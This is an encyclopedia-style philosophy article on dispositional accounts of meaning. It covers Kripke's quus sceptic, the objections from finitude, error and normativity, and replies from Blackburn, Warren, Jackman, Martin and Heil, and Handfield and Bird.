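# Dispositional accounts of meaning and Kripke's objections from finitude, error and normativity

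## Meaning addition as a disposition, and Kripke's three objections

A dispositional account of meaning is an attempt to explain what people mean by their words in terms of how they are disposed to use them. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain stimulus, as a fragile glass tends to break when something hits it. Present debate about such accounts mostly starts from *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), by the American philosopher Saul Kripke. Kripke presents an argument he drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), while warning that Wittgenstein might not have approved of the wording. He gives the argument to an imaginary sceptic, who concludes that no fact about a person makes it true that the person means one thing rather than another by a word. Kripke found that conclusion intolerable as it stands, and later in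 the book he looks for a way to go on talking about meaning without such facts. Defenders of the dispositional account instead reject the sceptic's conclusion, because they think there is such a fact and that it is a disposition.

### The sceptic's question

Suppose that Jones has never added numbers as large as 57. (Everyone has done only finitely many sums, so some such limit exists for everyone.) Someone now asks her for 68 + 57. She works it out, checks it and answers 125. The sceptic tells her that if she wants to use "plus" as she always has, she should answer 5, because what she has always meant by "plus" is another function, quus, also called quaddition:

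x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum that Jones has ever done fits quus as well as it fits addition. Kripke agrees that it is wild to suggest that Jones means quus. But if the suggestion is false, some fact about Jones must make it false, and the sceptic asks what that fact is.

The sum of 68 and 57 is 125 whatever Jones means, and the dispute is over which function her word stood for. Kripke lets Jones recall everything she ever did or thought and cite facts of any kind, mental or behavioural. Graeme Forbes, in *Skepticism and Semantic Knowledge*, accordingly reads the question as being about what would make it the case that a speaker's understanding has stayed the same, not how the speaker knows that it has. That is the usual reading, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) records some dissent.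 The missing item is a meaning-constituting fact, a fact about the speaker that makes it true that she means one thing rather than another.

Jones might cite a rule she learned as a child: to add x and y, count out x marbles, count out y marbles, combine the heaps and count them all. But she has counted only finitely many heaps, so the sceptic can ask whether by "count" she meant counting or "quounting", which matches counting in every case so far but differs in some later ones. If she offers a rule for "count", the sceptic can ask the same question about the words in that rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* describes the same problem for "green", by which Jones may always have meant *grue*, a word that applies to green things up to some future date and to blue things after it.

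Kripke places two conditions on an answer (p. 11). The fact Jones cites must pick out addition rather than quus or any other rival. It must also show why she is justified in answering "125", so that "125" is what she should say rather than a guess. Almost everyone accepts the first condition, but philosophers have read the second in several ways. Some take it to mean that a speaker is obliged to use her words in certain ways, others that she must be able to give what she meant as her reason for answering as she does.

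### The simple dispositional account

There is an obvious thing for Jones to say. Nobody had asked her for 68 + 57, but if somebody had, she would have answered 125 and not 5. Jackman, in *Answering Kripke's Skeptic*, calls this the naive response and thinks that it is a perfectly good one. Kripke turns it into a theory (pp. 22–23), the simple dispositional account:

*A speaker means addition by "plus" if and only if, for all numbers x and y, the speaker is disposed to answer "What is x plus y?" with the sum of x and y.*

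The account of meaning quus is the same, except that "quum", Kripke's word for the number that quus gives, replaces "sum". The theorist identifies the function Jones means from the answers she is disposed to give, rather than first settling that she means addition and then predicting her answers. A correct answer is by definition one that accords with those dispositions.

The account has several attractions. Jones's past answers fit both plus and quus, but she can also have a disposition towards sums she never attempts, just as a glass can be fragile though nothing ever strikes it. On this account, if she would have said "125", she did not mean the function that gives 5. Jones also does not have to interpret a disposition before she acts on it, as she would have to interpret an instruction, so the regress from "plus" to "count" and onwards does not obviously start. And the theorist can describe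 the disposition without words like "means" or "intends", which suits anyone who hopes to fit meaning into a scientific picture of human beings. Philosophers commonly analyse a disposition as what a thing would do if the stimulus came. This analysis needs care, but Kripke's objections do not depend on the details.

### Finitude

Kripke's first complaint is that nobody has all the dispositions that the account requires (pp. 26–27).

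1. If Jones means addition by "plus", then, on the simple account, she is disposed to answer every "plus" question with the sum.
2. Some numbers are too long for her to take in. Faced with two of them she would shrug, or die of old age before the questioner had finished.
3. So there are "plus" questions that she is not disposed to answer with the sum.
4. So she does not mean addition by "plus", and nor does anybody else.

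A defender will want to give up the first premise and say that it is enough to give the sum for numbers within one's reach. The sceptic then redefines quus so that it agrees with addition for every pair of numbers small enough for Jones to have any disposition to add them, and gives 5 for all other pairs. The original quus differed from addition starting at 57, and was ruled out because she would have said "125". Since the new one differs only where she would say nothing, her dispositions do not favour either function.

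At one point Kripke writes as though the problem were that a person's dispositions are finite in total. Guardo (2012), in *Rule-Following, Ideal Conditions and Finkish Dispositions*, points out that the argument needs only the weaker claim that they cover a finite part of addition. He adds that if correct answers are those that accord with Jones's dispositions, then, awkwardly, a shrug is the correct response when Jones is asked to add two enormous numbers.

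*A Critique of Kripke's Finitude Argument*, an unsigned paper, argues that it is unreasonable to ask so much of Jones. It proposes that a speaker means addition if she is disposed to give the sum of any numbers she can in principle grasp, and if addition is the simplest function that matches those answers. The first condition also holds for the redefined quus, so only the second can rule it out. Kripke considers simplicity separately (pp. 37–40) and is not persuaded. An observer might settle on the simplest hypothesis about someone's answers, but Jones does not find out what she means by looking for the best explanation of her own answers.

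### Error

The second objection concerns sums small enough for a person to work out. Smith, for example, never carries. For 19 + 19, she adds the nines to get 18, writes the 8 and forgets the 1. She then adds the two tens digits and writes 2, so she would answer 28 every time. When no column reaches ten, as in 23 + 45, she answers correctly.

A defender of the simple account cannot give the natural description of Smith, which is that she means addition and is bad at it. On that account, she does not mean addition, because she is not disposed to answer every "plus" question with the sum. Her answers fit addition without carrying, for which 28 is the correct value, so the account implies that she calculates that function infallibly. More generally, the account makes any settled tendency to err part of what defines a correct answer. The defender cannot reply that Smith is trying to add and failing,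 because her dispositions were supposed to settle what she is trying to do.

Jackman thinks this counts only against accounts on which a single disposition fixes each word's meaning, since a speaker who follows that disposition can't be wrong. If meaning instead depends on all of a speaker's dispositions together, she can make mistakes. Someone who calls a raccoon "cat" at dusk is mistaken because she is more firmly disposed to call it a raccoon in better light and to deny that cats turn into raccoons when one walks up to them. Smith may be in a similar position. If she would count two heaps of 19 marbles, put them together and report 38, her answer of 28 conflicts with something else she is disposed to do. This seems right, but it doesn't cover the case where Smith's counting, checking and shopping all agree with 28. In that case, it is less clear that she means addition.

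The possibility of error also widens the sceptic's question. If settled dispositions can be mistaken, so can past answers, and the sceptic can also ask about sums Jones has already done. Guardo (2023) complains in *A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein's Challenge* that most presentations limit the puzzle to new kinds of cases, contrary to Kripke's intentions.

### "Will answer" and "should answer"

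Kripke would still object to the dispositional account if Jones had no limits and made no slips, so that she was disposed to give the sum of any two numbers. On that account, if Jones means addition, she *will* answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57. Kripke holds instead (p. 37) that if she means addition, she *should* answer 125, provided she intends to keep to what she meant before. When Jones gives a different answer because she is tired or finds the sum too hard, the prediction is false, but it is still true that she should have said 125.

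Kripke argues that what a speaker means bears on what she should answer, while a disposition concerns only what she would answer. He infers that her meaning addition cannot consist in a disposition, and he says that almost all the objections to the dispositional account reduce to this one (p. 24).

The strength of the argument depends on what "should" means. It might mean only that 125 is the correct answer for someone who means addition. Nobody denies that, and an account that succeeded in picking out addition would already explain it. But "should" might also mean that Jones has an obligation, or at least a reason, to say 125, and it is hard to see how a mere tendency could supply either. Whether meaning is normative in this stronger sense is disputed. Jackman accepts that Jones must be able to justify her answer but doubts that she needs instructions to do so, since she can show that "125"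 coheres with the rest of her use.

Philosophers classify the objections differently. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups the error objection with normativity, as a failure to count mistakes as mistakes. Guardo separates the two, which seems clearer. Smith's case shows that the simple account picks out the wrong function, so the account would fail Kripke's first condition even if nothing about meaning were normative.

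### Ideal conditions

The obvious repair is to say that Jones means addition if she would give the sum of any two numbers under ideal conditions, with enough memory, enough time and no lapses. That would deal with both finitude and error. Kripke replies (pp. 27–32) that nobody can say what these conditions are.

One way to describe the idealized conditions is in physical terms. Jones would have enough extra brain matter to hold any number, and what Kripke calls a "magic elixir" would prolong her life. Kripke says we have no idea how she would then answer a "plus" question about two gigantic numbers. She might go mad, or answer according to some quus-like rule.

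The other way is to stipulate that Jones can carry out her intentions with respect to large numbers, and does. She will then give the sum if she intends addition by "plus". But what she intends by "plus" is what is in question, so the account is circular. Smith raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If we define the ideal conditions as those in which she remembers to carry, we have already assumed that carrying is part of what she is trying to do.

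Podlaskowski and Jones (2012), in *Idealizing, Abstracting, And Semantic Dispositionalism*, find a connection between the two difficulties. A single trait can be idealised in many ways. A speaker could be given twice her memory, unlimited memory in a carbon-based brain, or unlimited memory in a silicon one, and for all anyone knows the carbon version adds while the silicon version quadds. Something has to determine which version counts, and only the fact that the speaker means addition seems able to do so. Guardo rejects the ideal-conditions account on other grounds, but is less satisfied with Kripke's argument here. The account is circular if no one can specify the conditions without presupposing the right answers, but Kripke doesn't prove that no one can. He only assures readers that a little experimentation will bear him out.

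Jerry Fodor replies in *A Theory of Content* (1990) that physics would fail Kripke's standard too. Scientists state laws for perfectly elastic molecules and frictionless planes. Perfectly elastic collisions would require a world without electrical forces between molecules, and no one knows what such a world would be like, yet physicists accept the laws. So Fodor sees nothing wrong with a law that if people had unbounded memory then, other things being equal, they could compute m + n for any m and n. Lipton (1999) goes further in *All Else Being Equal*, saying that most laws hold only when all else is equal. Forbes also thinks the dispositional reply is better than Kripke allows.

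Fodor is surely right that one need not know everything about an imaginary situation to know something about it. The harder matter is whether anyone knows the one thing required, that Jones would give sums there. Martin Kusch argued in 2005 that the comparison with physics fails on just this point. Kowalenko (2008), in *How (not) to think about idealisation and ceteris paribus-laws*, reports three contrasts that Kusch drew with the ideal gas law:

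- The gas law belongs to an established theory, the kinetic theory of gases. Fodor's law belongs to none.
- Real gases come close to the behaviour that the law predicts. No real adder comes close to adding numbers that dwarf the count of atoms in the universe.
- Physicists can take the idealisation out again, by allowing for the attraction between molecules, and their predictions improve. It is unclear what the corresponding step would be for Jones.

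Kowalenko rejects all three as tests of a good idealisation. Scientists may discover a new law before the theory it will belong to. Making an idealisation more realistic also does not always improve its predictions. For example, a particle might be subject to a hundred forces along one line, the first ninety-nine equal in size and alternating in direction, and the last twice as big. A scientist who discovered them one at a time would get totals that swing back and forth, and would reach the right figure only with the hundredth. Some idealisations have a different purpose, which is to separate one component of a process from the others. Fodor's law, as Kowalenko understands it, separates the ability to add from the memory people use when they add.

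Kowalenko thinks psychology supports the separation. Young children seem to add by starting at the larger number and counting up, which takes a lot of working memory. In a 2005 study by Rivera and colleagues, older subjects answered faster than younger ones, but accuracy did not correlate with age. Kowalenko concludes that the children understood addition as well as the adults but had less efficient memories. He infers that memory can grow while the arithmetical part stays as it is, whereas Kusch had worried that the disposition itself would be lost in a brain the size of a universe.

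Podlaskowski and Jones prefer to leave memory out of the model rather than imagine it enlarged. A model of planetary motion that omits the planets' temperatures does not give them false temperatures. Since there is only one way to omit something, there is also no need to choose between carbon and silicon. Podlaskowski and Jones leave it to scientists to find out which traits are irrelevant to a speaker's competence with "plus", and are confident that this research need not presuppose what the speaker means.

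That confidence is hard to share without further argument. Competence with "plus" is competence at computing some function, and a researcher who sets aside the limits of memory as irrelevant has in effect assumed that the function continues past those limits. Kowalenko acknowledges that no study has directly investigated whether people asked to add are in fact adding. The findings about memory give some reason to expect that Jones would carry on as she does now if she had somewhat more memory. But they come entirely from numbers people can already handle, and for those numbers the redefined quus and addition give the same results.

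## Extended dispositions: repeated steps and corrected answers

Simon Blackburn (1984), in *The Individual Strikes Back*, tries to answer the finitude objection without imagining Jones with a bigger brain. He doubts that her dispositions are finite in the way Kripke needs. There are infinitely many places, times and surfaces at which a fragile glass could break. Presumably it would break if someone banged it on a rock on Alpha Centauri. The glass may be unable to get there because it would decay on the way, but nobody would conclude that it is fragile only with respect to places it can reach. Blackburn suggests that Jones's inability to finish a gigantic sum is the same kind of limitation.

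He proposes that a speaker means by "+" whichever function accords with her *extended dispositions*. An answer accords with them if it satisfies either of two clauses:

- Under the checking clause, it is the answer she is disposed to give and to keep after investigating.
- Under the repetition clause, it is the answer she would accept if she repeated, some number of times, procedures she is disposed to use. She need not be disposed to repeat them that many times.

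The checking clause is there to deal with error, and the repetition clause with finitude.

### Adding one column at a time

Column addition shows how the repetition clause could work. In each column Jones meets two digits, and she has either carried a 1 into the column or not. There are 100 pairs of digits, so there are 200 cases. In each case she writes a digit, carries a 1 or carries nothing, and moves one column to the left. (Where a number has run out of digits she treats the gap as 0.) For 68 + 57 she needs three of the 200:

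- 8 and 7, nothing carried in: write 5, carry 1
- 6 and 5, with 1 carried in: write 2, carry 1
- 0 and 0, with 1 carried in: write 1 and stop

Adding two trillion-digit numbers would take her about a trillion steps, but every step is one of the same 200. No step is harder than the ones in 68 + 57, and she never has to hold the whole numbers in her head. She would never finish, but she would reach the sum if she kept going.

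The sceptic can reply that perhaps Jones is disposed to write 5 and carry 1 for an 8 and a 7 only when the column is not part of some gigantic calculation. Blackburn compares this to suggesting that glass is not brittle but "shmittle", meaning that it breaks when struck except in certain circumstances that nobody has tried. Observation can't rule that out, but the same doubt applies to all dispositions, since ascribing any disposition involves a claim about unobserved occasions. Kripke meant his argument to work against people who accept dispositions and hope to explain meaning with them, so he can't rely on that doubt. Blackburn seems right about this, although it doesn't yet follow that Jones has the disposition he wants to ascribe to her.

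### Mistakes that survive checking

In his error objection, Kripke considers only the first answers a speaker is disposed to give. Blackburn points out that people, and even calculators, can also be disposed to withdraw an answer and substitute another. Smith, who never carries, might answer 28 to 19 + 19. If she would change her answer to 38 after counting, and stay with it, then 28 is a mistake.

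Now suppose that she goes over her columns again, gets 28 again and never corrects it. By the checking clause, 28 accords with her extended dispositions, so the account implies that she means addition without carrying. The repetition clause has the same implication, because carrying is not among the steps she is disposed to repeat. A defender might accept this if nothing would ever lead Smith to give up 28. The case is harder if she would keep 28 after rereading her columns but drop it if a friend laid out marbles. Whether she would keep 28 "after investigation" then depends on which checks count as investigation, and the defender has to choose them without assuming that the right ones lead to the sum.

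Blackburn's test case is a pair of calculators. The makers of one wanted it to add, but a hardware fault makes it compute a bent function, his term for functions like quus. The makers of the other wanted it to compute that same bent function. The two machines may be physically identical and have all the same dispositions, yet only the first gives wrong answers. Blackburn concludes that the standard of correctness for a calculator comes from outside the machine. He thinks a dispositional account can still work if it includes more than the simple disposition to give answers, such as the owners' disposition to send the faulty adder back.

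Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, takes a similar case from Edward Stabler and draws a more pessimistic conclusion. A plain wire that passes on every pulse it receives computes the function that returns each number unchanged. Suppose it melts after 57 pulses. We would say that it broke down, unless its engineer had wanted a device that conducts 57 pulses and then stops, in which case it worked as intended. What a machine computes therefore depends on what its designer regards as normal operation. Jones has no designer, and she cannot fix her own normal operation by intending it, because what she intends is also in question. The standard for her normal operation would have to come from her further dispositions or from the people around her. On an account that uses only a speaker's dispositions, two speakers with all the same dispositions would have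 to mean the same thing. The calculators don't refute that, because their makers differ.

### What Blackburn concedes

Blackburn agrees with Kripke that extended dispositions can at most supply standards for selecting the function a speaker means. They can't explain what it is for her to be *faithful* to a rule she adopted earlier, so Blackburn leaves Kripke's normativity objection unanswered.

Blackburn does think that dispositions must be able to supply the standards, because the alternative is no better off. The solution Kripke offers on Wittgenstein's behalf appeals to the community, whose members accept Jones as meaning addition when her answers agree with theirs often enough. But communities do not calculate with gigantic numbers either, so if the limits of Jones's dispositions leave open which function she means, the limits of everybody's dispositions do too. Kripke could answer that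 the community only has to treat its members as adders, not pick out a function. Blackburn replies that Jones can then treat herself as faithful to her earlier self in the same way. This is a good argument against preferring the community to the individual on grounds of finitude, but it gives little support to the claim that dispositions succeed, since both could fail.

Blackburn also doubts that a secret quus-user could be just like everyone else until a case arises where quus and addition differ. Suppose a foreman tells a bricklayer to add bricks to a stack two at a time, and the bricklayer takes this to mean two at a time up to 1000 and four at a time after that. He may well react differently to the foreman straight away, perhaps because he can't carry four bricks. This argument is persuasive when people can reach the point where the two rules diverge. It has less force against the redefined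 quus, which differs from addition only in cases nobody will ever have to act on.

### Infinitely many strikings, unboundedly large sums

In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rule-following (revised November 2026), Alexander Miller and Olivia Sultanescu object to Blackburn's word "procedure", because using a procedure is following a rule, and the sceptic is asking whether Jones follows any rule. We can describe the column example without the word by saying only that Jones is disposed to write certain marks when she sees certain others, but then we have to say how the steps combine into a function. One way of combining them, "Write the digits side by side, unless there are more than a trillion of them, in which case the answer is 5", fits everything Jones will ever write. Blackburn's best reply is probably that this would require Jones to be sensitive to the length of the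 sum, and that nothing in her dispositions suggests that she is.

Lane, in *Semantic Dispositionalism and the Rule-Following Paradox*, identifies a more basic assumption that dispositionalists make, which is that a speaker meets the same sign on different occasions. To arrive at 200 cases, one must already count different 8s as the same digit, and Lane argues that explaining what makes two marks the same sign raises the original problem again. A defender would presumably answer that Jones's eyes and hands respond alike to marks of similar shape, and that this requires no rule.

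Boghossian's main objection is to the comparison with the glass. He grants that a finite thing can have a disposition that covers infinitely many cases, but it doesn't follow that it has any particular disposition of this kind, so each claim needs examining separately. One can hit a glass at infinitely many angles and points, and none of these blows requires the glass to be more than the physical object it is. Sums, however, require more of Jones as the numbers grow, because she has to take the numbers in before she can respond to them. Nothing in the nature of a short-lived creature gives her the capacity to take in arbitrarily large numbers.

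Miller and Sultanescu apply this to Alpha Centauri. The glass would have the same physical make-up there as here, and would break because of it. Jones, they suppose, would need a brain the size of the universe. With a brain like that she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, which hardly shows that she has it in her to become world champion. Boghossian's example is a Volkswagen Golf, which is not disposed to overtake a Bentley merely because it would do so if it had the power of a Ferrari. We may ask what Jones would say if she were sober and well rested, but we have to hold her cognitive powers more or less fixed. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Miller and Sultanescu add that this isn't the general scepticism about dispositions that Blackburn dismissed. They are not saying that nobody can know what Jones's extended disposition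 is, but that she has none. (They point readers to a 2025 paper by Sultanescu for more on Kripke's remarks about finitude.)

This objection is strong against anyone who says that Jones is disposed to *answer* gigantic sums. It is less clearly an objection to the repetition clause, which doesn't require her to have that disposition. With pencil and paper she needs to attend to only two digits and a carry at a time, so she would need a very long life and a great deal of paper rather than an enormous brain. Boghossian could fairly reply that letting Jones add for a trillion years doesn't hold her powers fixed. He and a defender of the repetition clause disagree about whether Jones's disposition to take each step settles where the steps lead, even though she could never take them all. The checking clause can't help here, as Boghossian also notes, because Jones has no dispositions to revise answers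 that she has no disposition to give.

### Warren's composite dispositions

Jared Warren's *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020) offers the most discussed successor to Blackburn's account. ("Kripkenstein" is a nickname for Wittgenstein as Kripke presents him.) Warren builds a composite disposition out of what he calls singular ones. In the column example, the singular dispositions would be those for the single steps, and the composite would extend to sums that Jones could never complete. It extends to them correctly only if the steps are right, and Warren accepts that his answer to finitude therefore depends on an answer to error. In place of Blackburn's checking clause he uses three conditions, which Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, sets out:

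- A situation is *normal* if nothing inside or outside the speaker is interfering with her general cognitive functioning. She isn't drunk or exhausted, for example, and there are no mind-bending chemicals in the air.
- A disposition is *general* if she responds in the given way in the overwhelming majority of situations of the relevant class.
- It is *stable* if the proportion of other responses tends to zero as she makes more and more independent attempts.

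Warren's character Ludwig makes a mistake when he forgets to carry the 1 at the seventeenth step of a sum, because in normal situations he has a general and stable disposition to carry it there. Warren states his conditions without mentioning meaning or addition. He determines what counts as interference by appealing to the circumstances in which human cognitive mechanisms evolved and developed. Oxygen therefore doesn't count as interference, though Ludwig would calculate differently without it. Boghossian doubts that biology can help with finitude, because what people do with numbers beyond their reach would make no difference to natural selection. But Warren needs biology only to say when someone is functioning normally while taking one small step. Smith is still a problem for Warren, because she fails to carry even when rested and sober.

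Miller and Sultanescu raise a more general difficulty. For simplicity, they discuss a disposition to give the sum rather than one made up of steps. Jones could have this disposition whether she means addition, which would make her answers correct, or some quus-like function, which would make many of them wrong. There are infinitely many such functions, and Miller and Sultanescu ask how a description of normal situations could exclude them all without including the fact that Jones means addition.

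One might complain that this confuses logical consistency with metaphysical determination. Logic alone doesn't rule out that the stuff in a glass is H2O but not water, yet being H2O is what makes it water. Similarly, a disposition might constitute meaning addition even if nobody could deduce one from the other. Miller and Sultanescu consider this complaint in their notes and reply that their point concerns how Warren specifies the disposition. He needs a reason to think that a description free of semantic terms will pick out the situations that determine addition rather than some other function Jones might have meant. Warren can say that he didn't choose sobriety and rest because they favour sums, since they matter to every kind of thinking. But he still needs a reason to think that dispositions in those situations fix meaning while those of a tired or drunk Jones do not.

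Berg looks for cases in which a speaker meets Warren's conditions but the account still gets her meaning wrong. One involves *temporal quaddition*. If Jones's successive attempts at a sum are numbered, temporal quaddition requires the quum at prime-numbered attempts and the sum at all others. If Jones always gives the sum, she departs from temporal quaddition only at the primes. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, making up 25% of the first 100 numbers but less than 8% of the first million. The proportion of her answers that conflict with temporal quaddition therefore tends to zero, so temporal quaddition passes the stability test, as addition does. Warren could say that Jones means whichever function her answers fit *best*, but that would be a new condition.

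Berg's other cases concern ordinary nouns:

- On a foggy night a speaker calls some cows "horses". The situation is not normal, and Berg argues that if Warren appeals to what she would say in a normal one, he is back with ideal conditions and their circularity.
- A speaker takes distant white horses for unicorns and calls them "unicorns". She means *unicorn*, but not because she applies the word to unicorns and nothing else, since there are none.
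- A speaker calls both elms and beeches "elms", while knowing that they are different kinds of tree. Warren's account implies that by "elm" she means *elm or beech*.

The fog case seems the least troublesome. Someone standing in fog already has the disposition to call those animals cows in daylight, just as a glass in its box is already fragile, so Warren doesn't have to attribute to her any abilities she lacks. The unicorn case is a problem for any account on which a noun's meaning depends on the things people apply it to, but it isn't obviously a problem for an account of "plus". The elm case is harder to explain away, because the speaker makes the mistake consistently, even in good light and with a clear head.

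Berg also questions Warren's admission that errors may occur even in normal situations. If dispositions in normal situations set the standard, Berg asks, what could these be errors relative to? An occasional slip is an error relative to the speaker's own overwhelming pattern of response, but Warren has no such answer for a settled error like the one about elms.

### Letting every disposition count

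Blackburn and Warren each single out certain dispositions as the ones that fix meaning. Jackman's 2024 proposal, which lay behind the raccoon example, counts all of them. An interpreter starts from every sentence that a speaker holds true or would hold true, and looks for the assignment of meanings that best fits the whole collection. Some of the sentences will come out false, and sentences central to her thinking count for more than peripheral ones. This gives a dispositionalist more to say about the elms. The speaker calls beeches "elms", but she also insists that elms and beeches are different trees, and the second conviction may well outweigh the first. However, "holding true" may already be a semantic notion, in which case the account does not reduce meaning to something else, a consequence Jackman is willing to accept.

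Jackman also thinks that Kripke overlooks many of people's dispositions towards enormous numbers. Jones can't add two of them, but if she saw them written one above the other with 5 as the total, she would say that the total was wrong. Asked to add 1 to a numeral that ends in 7, she would change the 7 to an 8, however many digits came before it. She would also agree that adding the successor of y to x gives the successor of x + y, and would see no need to ask how large x and y were, whereas someone who meant a function that departs from addition for large enough numbers would need to ask.

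This bears on an argument of Boghossian's. Suppose Jones's dispositions make her mean addition and not a quus that differs from addition only for numbers too large for her to add. Everyone else has similar limits, so anyone whose answers fit addition within those limits also means addition. To mean that quus, a person would have to give answers within those limits that differ from addition, and therefore from the quus itself, which is absurd. So nobody could mean that quus by an undefined word, and Boghossian thinks this needs explaining. Jackman's explanation is that dispositions to give answers are not the only relevant ones. People who meant addition and people who meant such a quus could give all the same answers and still differ in whether they felt any need to check how big a number was.

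Jackman calls this only a start, and concedes that some rivals, such as a function whose value differs from the sum in a single digit, are harder to exclude than one that gives 5. Column addition suggests that many of these can be excluded too. To check a digit in the middle of a vast sum, Jones needs to know only the digits in that column and whether a 1 is carried in from the right. She can find out about the carry by looking right to the nearest column whose digits do not total nine. A 1 is carried if they total ten or more, but not if they total eight or less. Usually she would have to look only a column or two along, so if someone pointed to the wrong digit she would reject it. But in some sums the run of columns totalling nine is too long to read in a lifetime. She could not exclude a function that differs from addition only in those sums, and the sceptic needs only one such function.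 Jackman thinks that indeterminacy in such remote cases would be odd in mathematics but much less shocking than the original puzzle, because no one could ever produce a pair of numbers for which it made a difference.

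## Dispositions that are present but blocked

Blackburn and Warren answer Kripke by pointing to dispositions that he overlooked, whereas C. B. Martin and John Heil (1998), in *Rules and powers*, defend the one he considered, the disposition to give sums. A glass packed in foam is fragile although it would survive a fall. Jones might likewise have the disposition to give sums although she sometimes gives a wrong answer, or none. Toby Handfield and Alexander Bird (2008), in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, set out this defence and argue that it fails in many of the cases that matter. They conclude that defenders of a dispositional account had not yet begun the hardest part of the work, but not that such an account is impossible.

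### The conditional analysis

The finitude and error objections both move between what Jones *would* answer and what she is *disposed* to answer. These moves rely on the conditional analysis of dispositions:

*A thing is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if and only if it would give r if it received s.*

The finitude objection needs one half of this, namely that if Jones were disposed to give the sum of two gigantic numbers, she would give it if asked. She would not give it, so according to the objection she is not disposed to.

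The error objection needs the other half, which implies that if a thing would give a response, it is disposed to give it. Suppose someone asks Jones for 189 + 277, and she forgets to carry the 1 from 9 + 7 and answers 456 instead of 466. If she would answer 456, she is disposed to answer 456, so on the simple account she means a function for which 456 is correct. And since she would not answer 466, she is not disposed to, so she does not mean addition and has not made a mistake.

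The analysis is false, however. David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, credits the refutation to Martin and illustrates it with a sorcerer who is fond of a certain glass. The sorcerer does nothing to the glass now, but if anything struck it, he would cast a spell that made it unbreakable before it could break. So the glass would not break if struck. But it is exactly like the other glasses from the same production line, which are fragile. Lewis holds that things with the same intrinsic properties, under the same laws of nature, have the same dispositions. The sorcerer's glass is therefore fragile too, although the conditional is false of it.

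The sorcerer is a *fink*, something that removes a disposition when its stimulus arrives, before the response can occur. A fast circuit breaker does much the same to a live wire. A *mask* blocks the response but leaves the disposition in place. Someone who swallows a poison together with its antidote survives, but the antidote has not turned the poison into something harmless. (Lewis suspects that masks are partly a matter of book-keeping, since one could say instead that a poison is disposed to kill people who take it *without* the antidote.)

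The analysis also fails in the other direction, because an object can satisfy the conditional without having the disposition. Martin described a device that makes a dead wire live whenever a conductor touches it. The wire would carry a current if touched, but until then it is not disposed to. Handfield and Bird add the case of an iron pot with a grenade attached. The pot would break if someone hit it, but iron pots are not fragile.

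A few philosophers still defend the analysis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen say that a glass in protective packing is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck *without the packing*. That would not help Martin and Heil much. Jones would be disposed only to give sums when nothing interferes, and explaining what counts as interference risks the same circularity as explaining what counts as ideal conditions.

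### Interference from inside

According to Handfield and Bird, Martin and Heil propose that Jones follows the rule for addition because she has a disposition to give the correct answer, and that when she fails to give it, a fink or a mask is responsible. Some cases fit this well. If a loud noise makes Jones forget a carry she would otherwise have remembered, the noise has masked a disposition that she still has. A very long sum might instead confuse her so badly that she stops following the rule, which would be a fink. Handfield and Bird expect masks to be more common.

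The noise comes from outside Jones, as the sorcerer is outside the glass. But she might also forget to carry when adding 187 + 23 in a silent room with coffee, pencils and plenty of paper. The cause would then be something about Jones herself. Handfield and Bird argue that a thing with an internal fink or mask does not have the disposition at all.

Suppose that instead of watching the glass, the sorcerer enchants it in advance, giving it an intrinsic property that would change its structure the moment anything struck it. It still has the molecular structure of ordinary glass, but it seems wrong to call it fragile, because the sorcerer has made it sturdy by adding this property.

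Whether a uranium pile is disposed to melt down depends on which parts one includes. The uranium by itself has this disposition throughout. The uranium together with a set of raised boron rods also has it, but a separate fail-safe mechanism acts as a fink by dropping the rods into the pile when radiation rises. The whole reactor, made up of uranium, rods and mechanism, is not disposed to melt down.

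Handfield and Bird illustrate masks with two people who drink milk without discomfort. Joon's body does not produce lactase, the enzyme that breaks down lactose, so he mixes some into his drink. He is lactose intolerant, and the added enzyme masks his intolerance. Jim produces the enzyme naturally. If internal masks left dispositions in place, we could say that Jim is lactose intolerant too, and that his own enzyme permanently masks his intolerance. This seems the most persuasive of the examples, because it shows how easily we could then ascribe dispositions. We could equally say that Jones is disposed to answer 5 to 68 + 57, and that her habit of carrying the 1 and writing 125 masks this disposition.

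Michael Fara thinks that *temporary* internal masks are different. Someone who gets stomach-ache from lemons can avoid it by drinking milk first, but they still have the disposition to get it. An operation that permanently improved their digestion would remove the disposition. Handfield and Bird are not sure that milk lining a stomach is intrinsic to the person, any more than someone sitting in an office is intrinsic to the office. But they are willing to grant the exception, which helps Martin and Heil because someone too drunk to add may still have the disposition to add.

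Appealing to masks does not help with permanent limits. Jones can't hold twenty-digit numbers in her head, can't write out numerals with ten billion digits, and will never have perfect concentration. According to Handfield and Bird, these limits do not mask a disposition to give the sum in every case, because someone with these limits has no such disposition. Martin and Heil apparently prefer to speak of capacities, which are weaker than dispositions. A non-smoker, for example, has the capacity to smoke but is not disposed to. Handfield and Bird reply that a person who will age and die lacks even the capacity to finish a long enough sum.

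The argument is stronger for finitude than for occasional slips. Jones's concentration is imperfect all her life, but each lapse is brief, and she may get 189 + 277 right nineteen times out of twenty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Manley and Wasserman propose that a thing has a disposition if it would give the response in a suitable proportion of the cases where the stimulus occurs. On that view, Jones is disposed to answer 466 even if she answers 456 today. The proposal does not help with sums she would never finish, or with Smith, who never carries.

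### The dispute over intrinsic finks

Whether a thing can have a disposition together with an internal fink is a question in metaphysics as well as in the theory of meaning. Choi says that it cannot, and that this is part of what separates dispositions from properties like shape. On his view, a triangle is still a triangle even if an intrinsic property would turn it into a rectangle when anyone began to count its corners, but a glass is not fragile if one of its own properties would make it lose its brittle structure when struck. Choi tests for a disposition by asking whether some exact intrinsic duplicate of the object, under the same laws, clearly has it. The glass that the sorcerer merely watches counts as fragile, since there are ordinary glasses just like it. The enchanted glass does not, because all of its duplicates are enchanted too.

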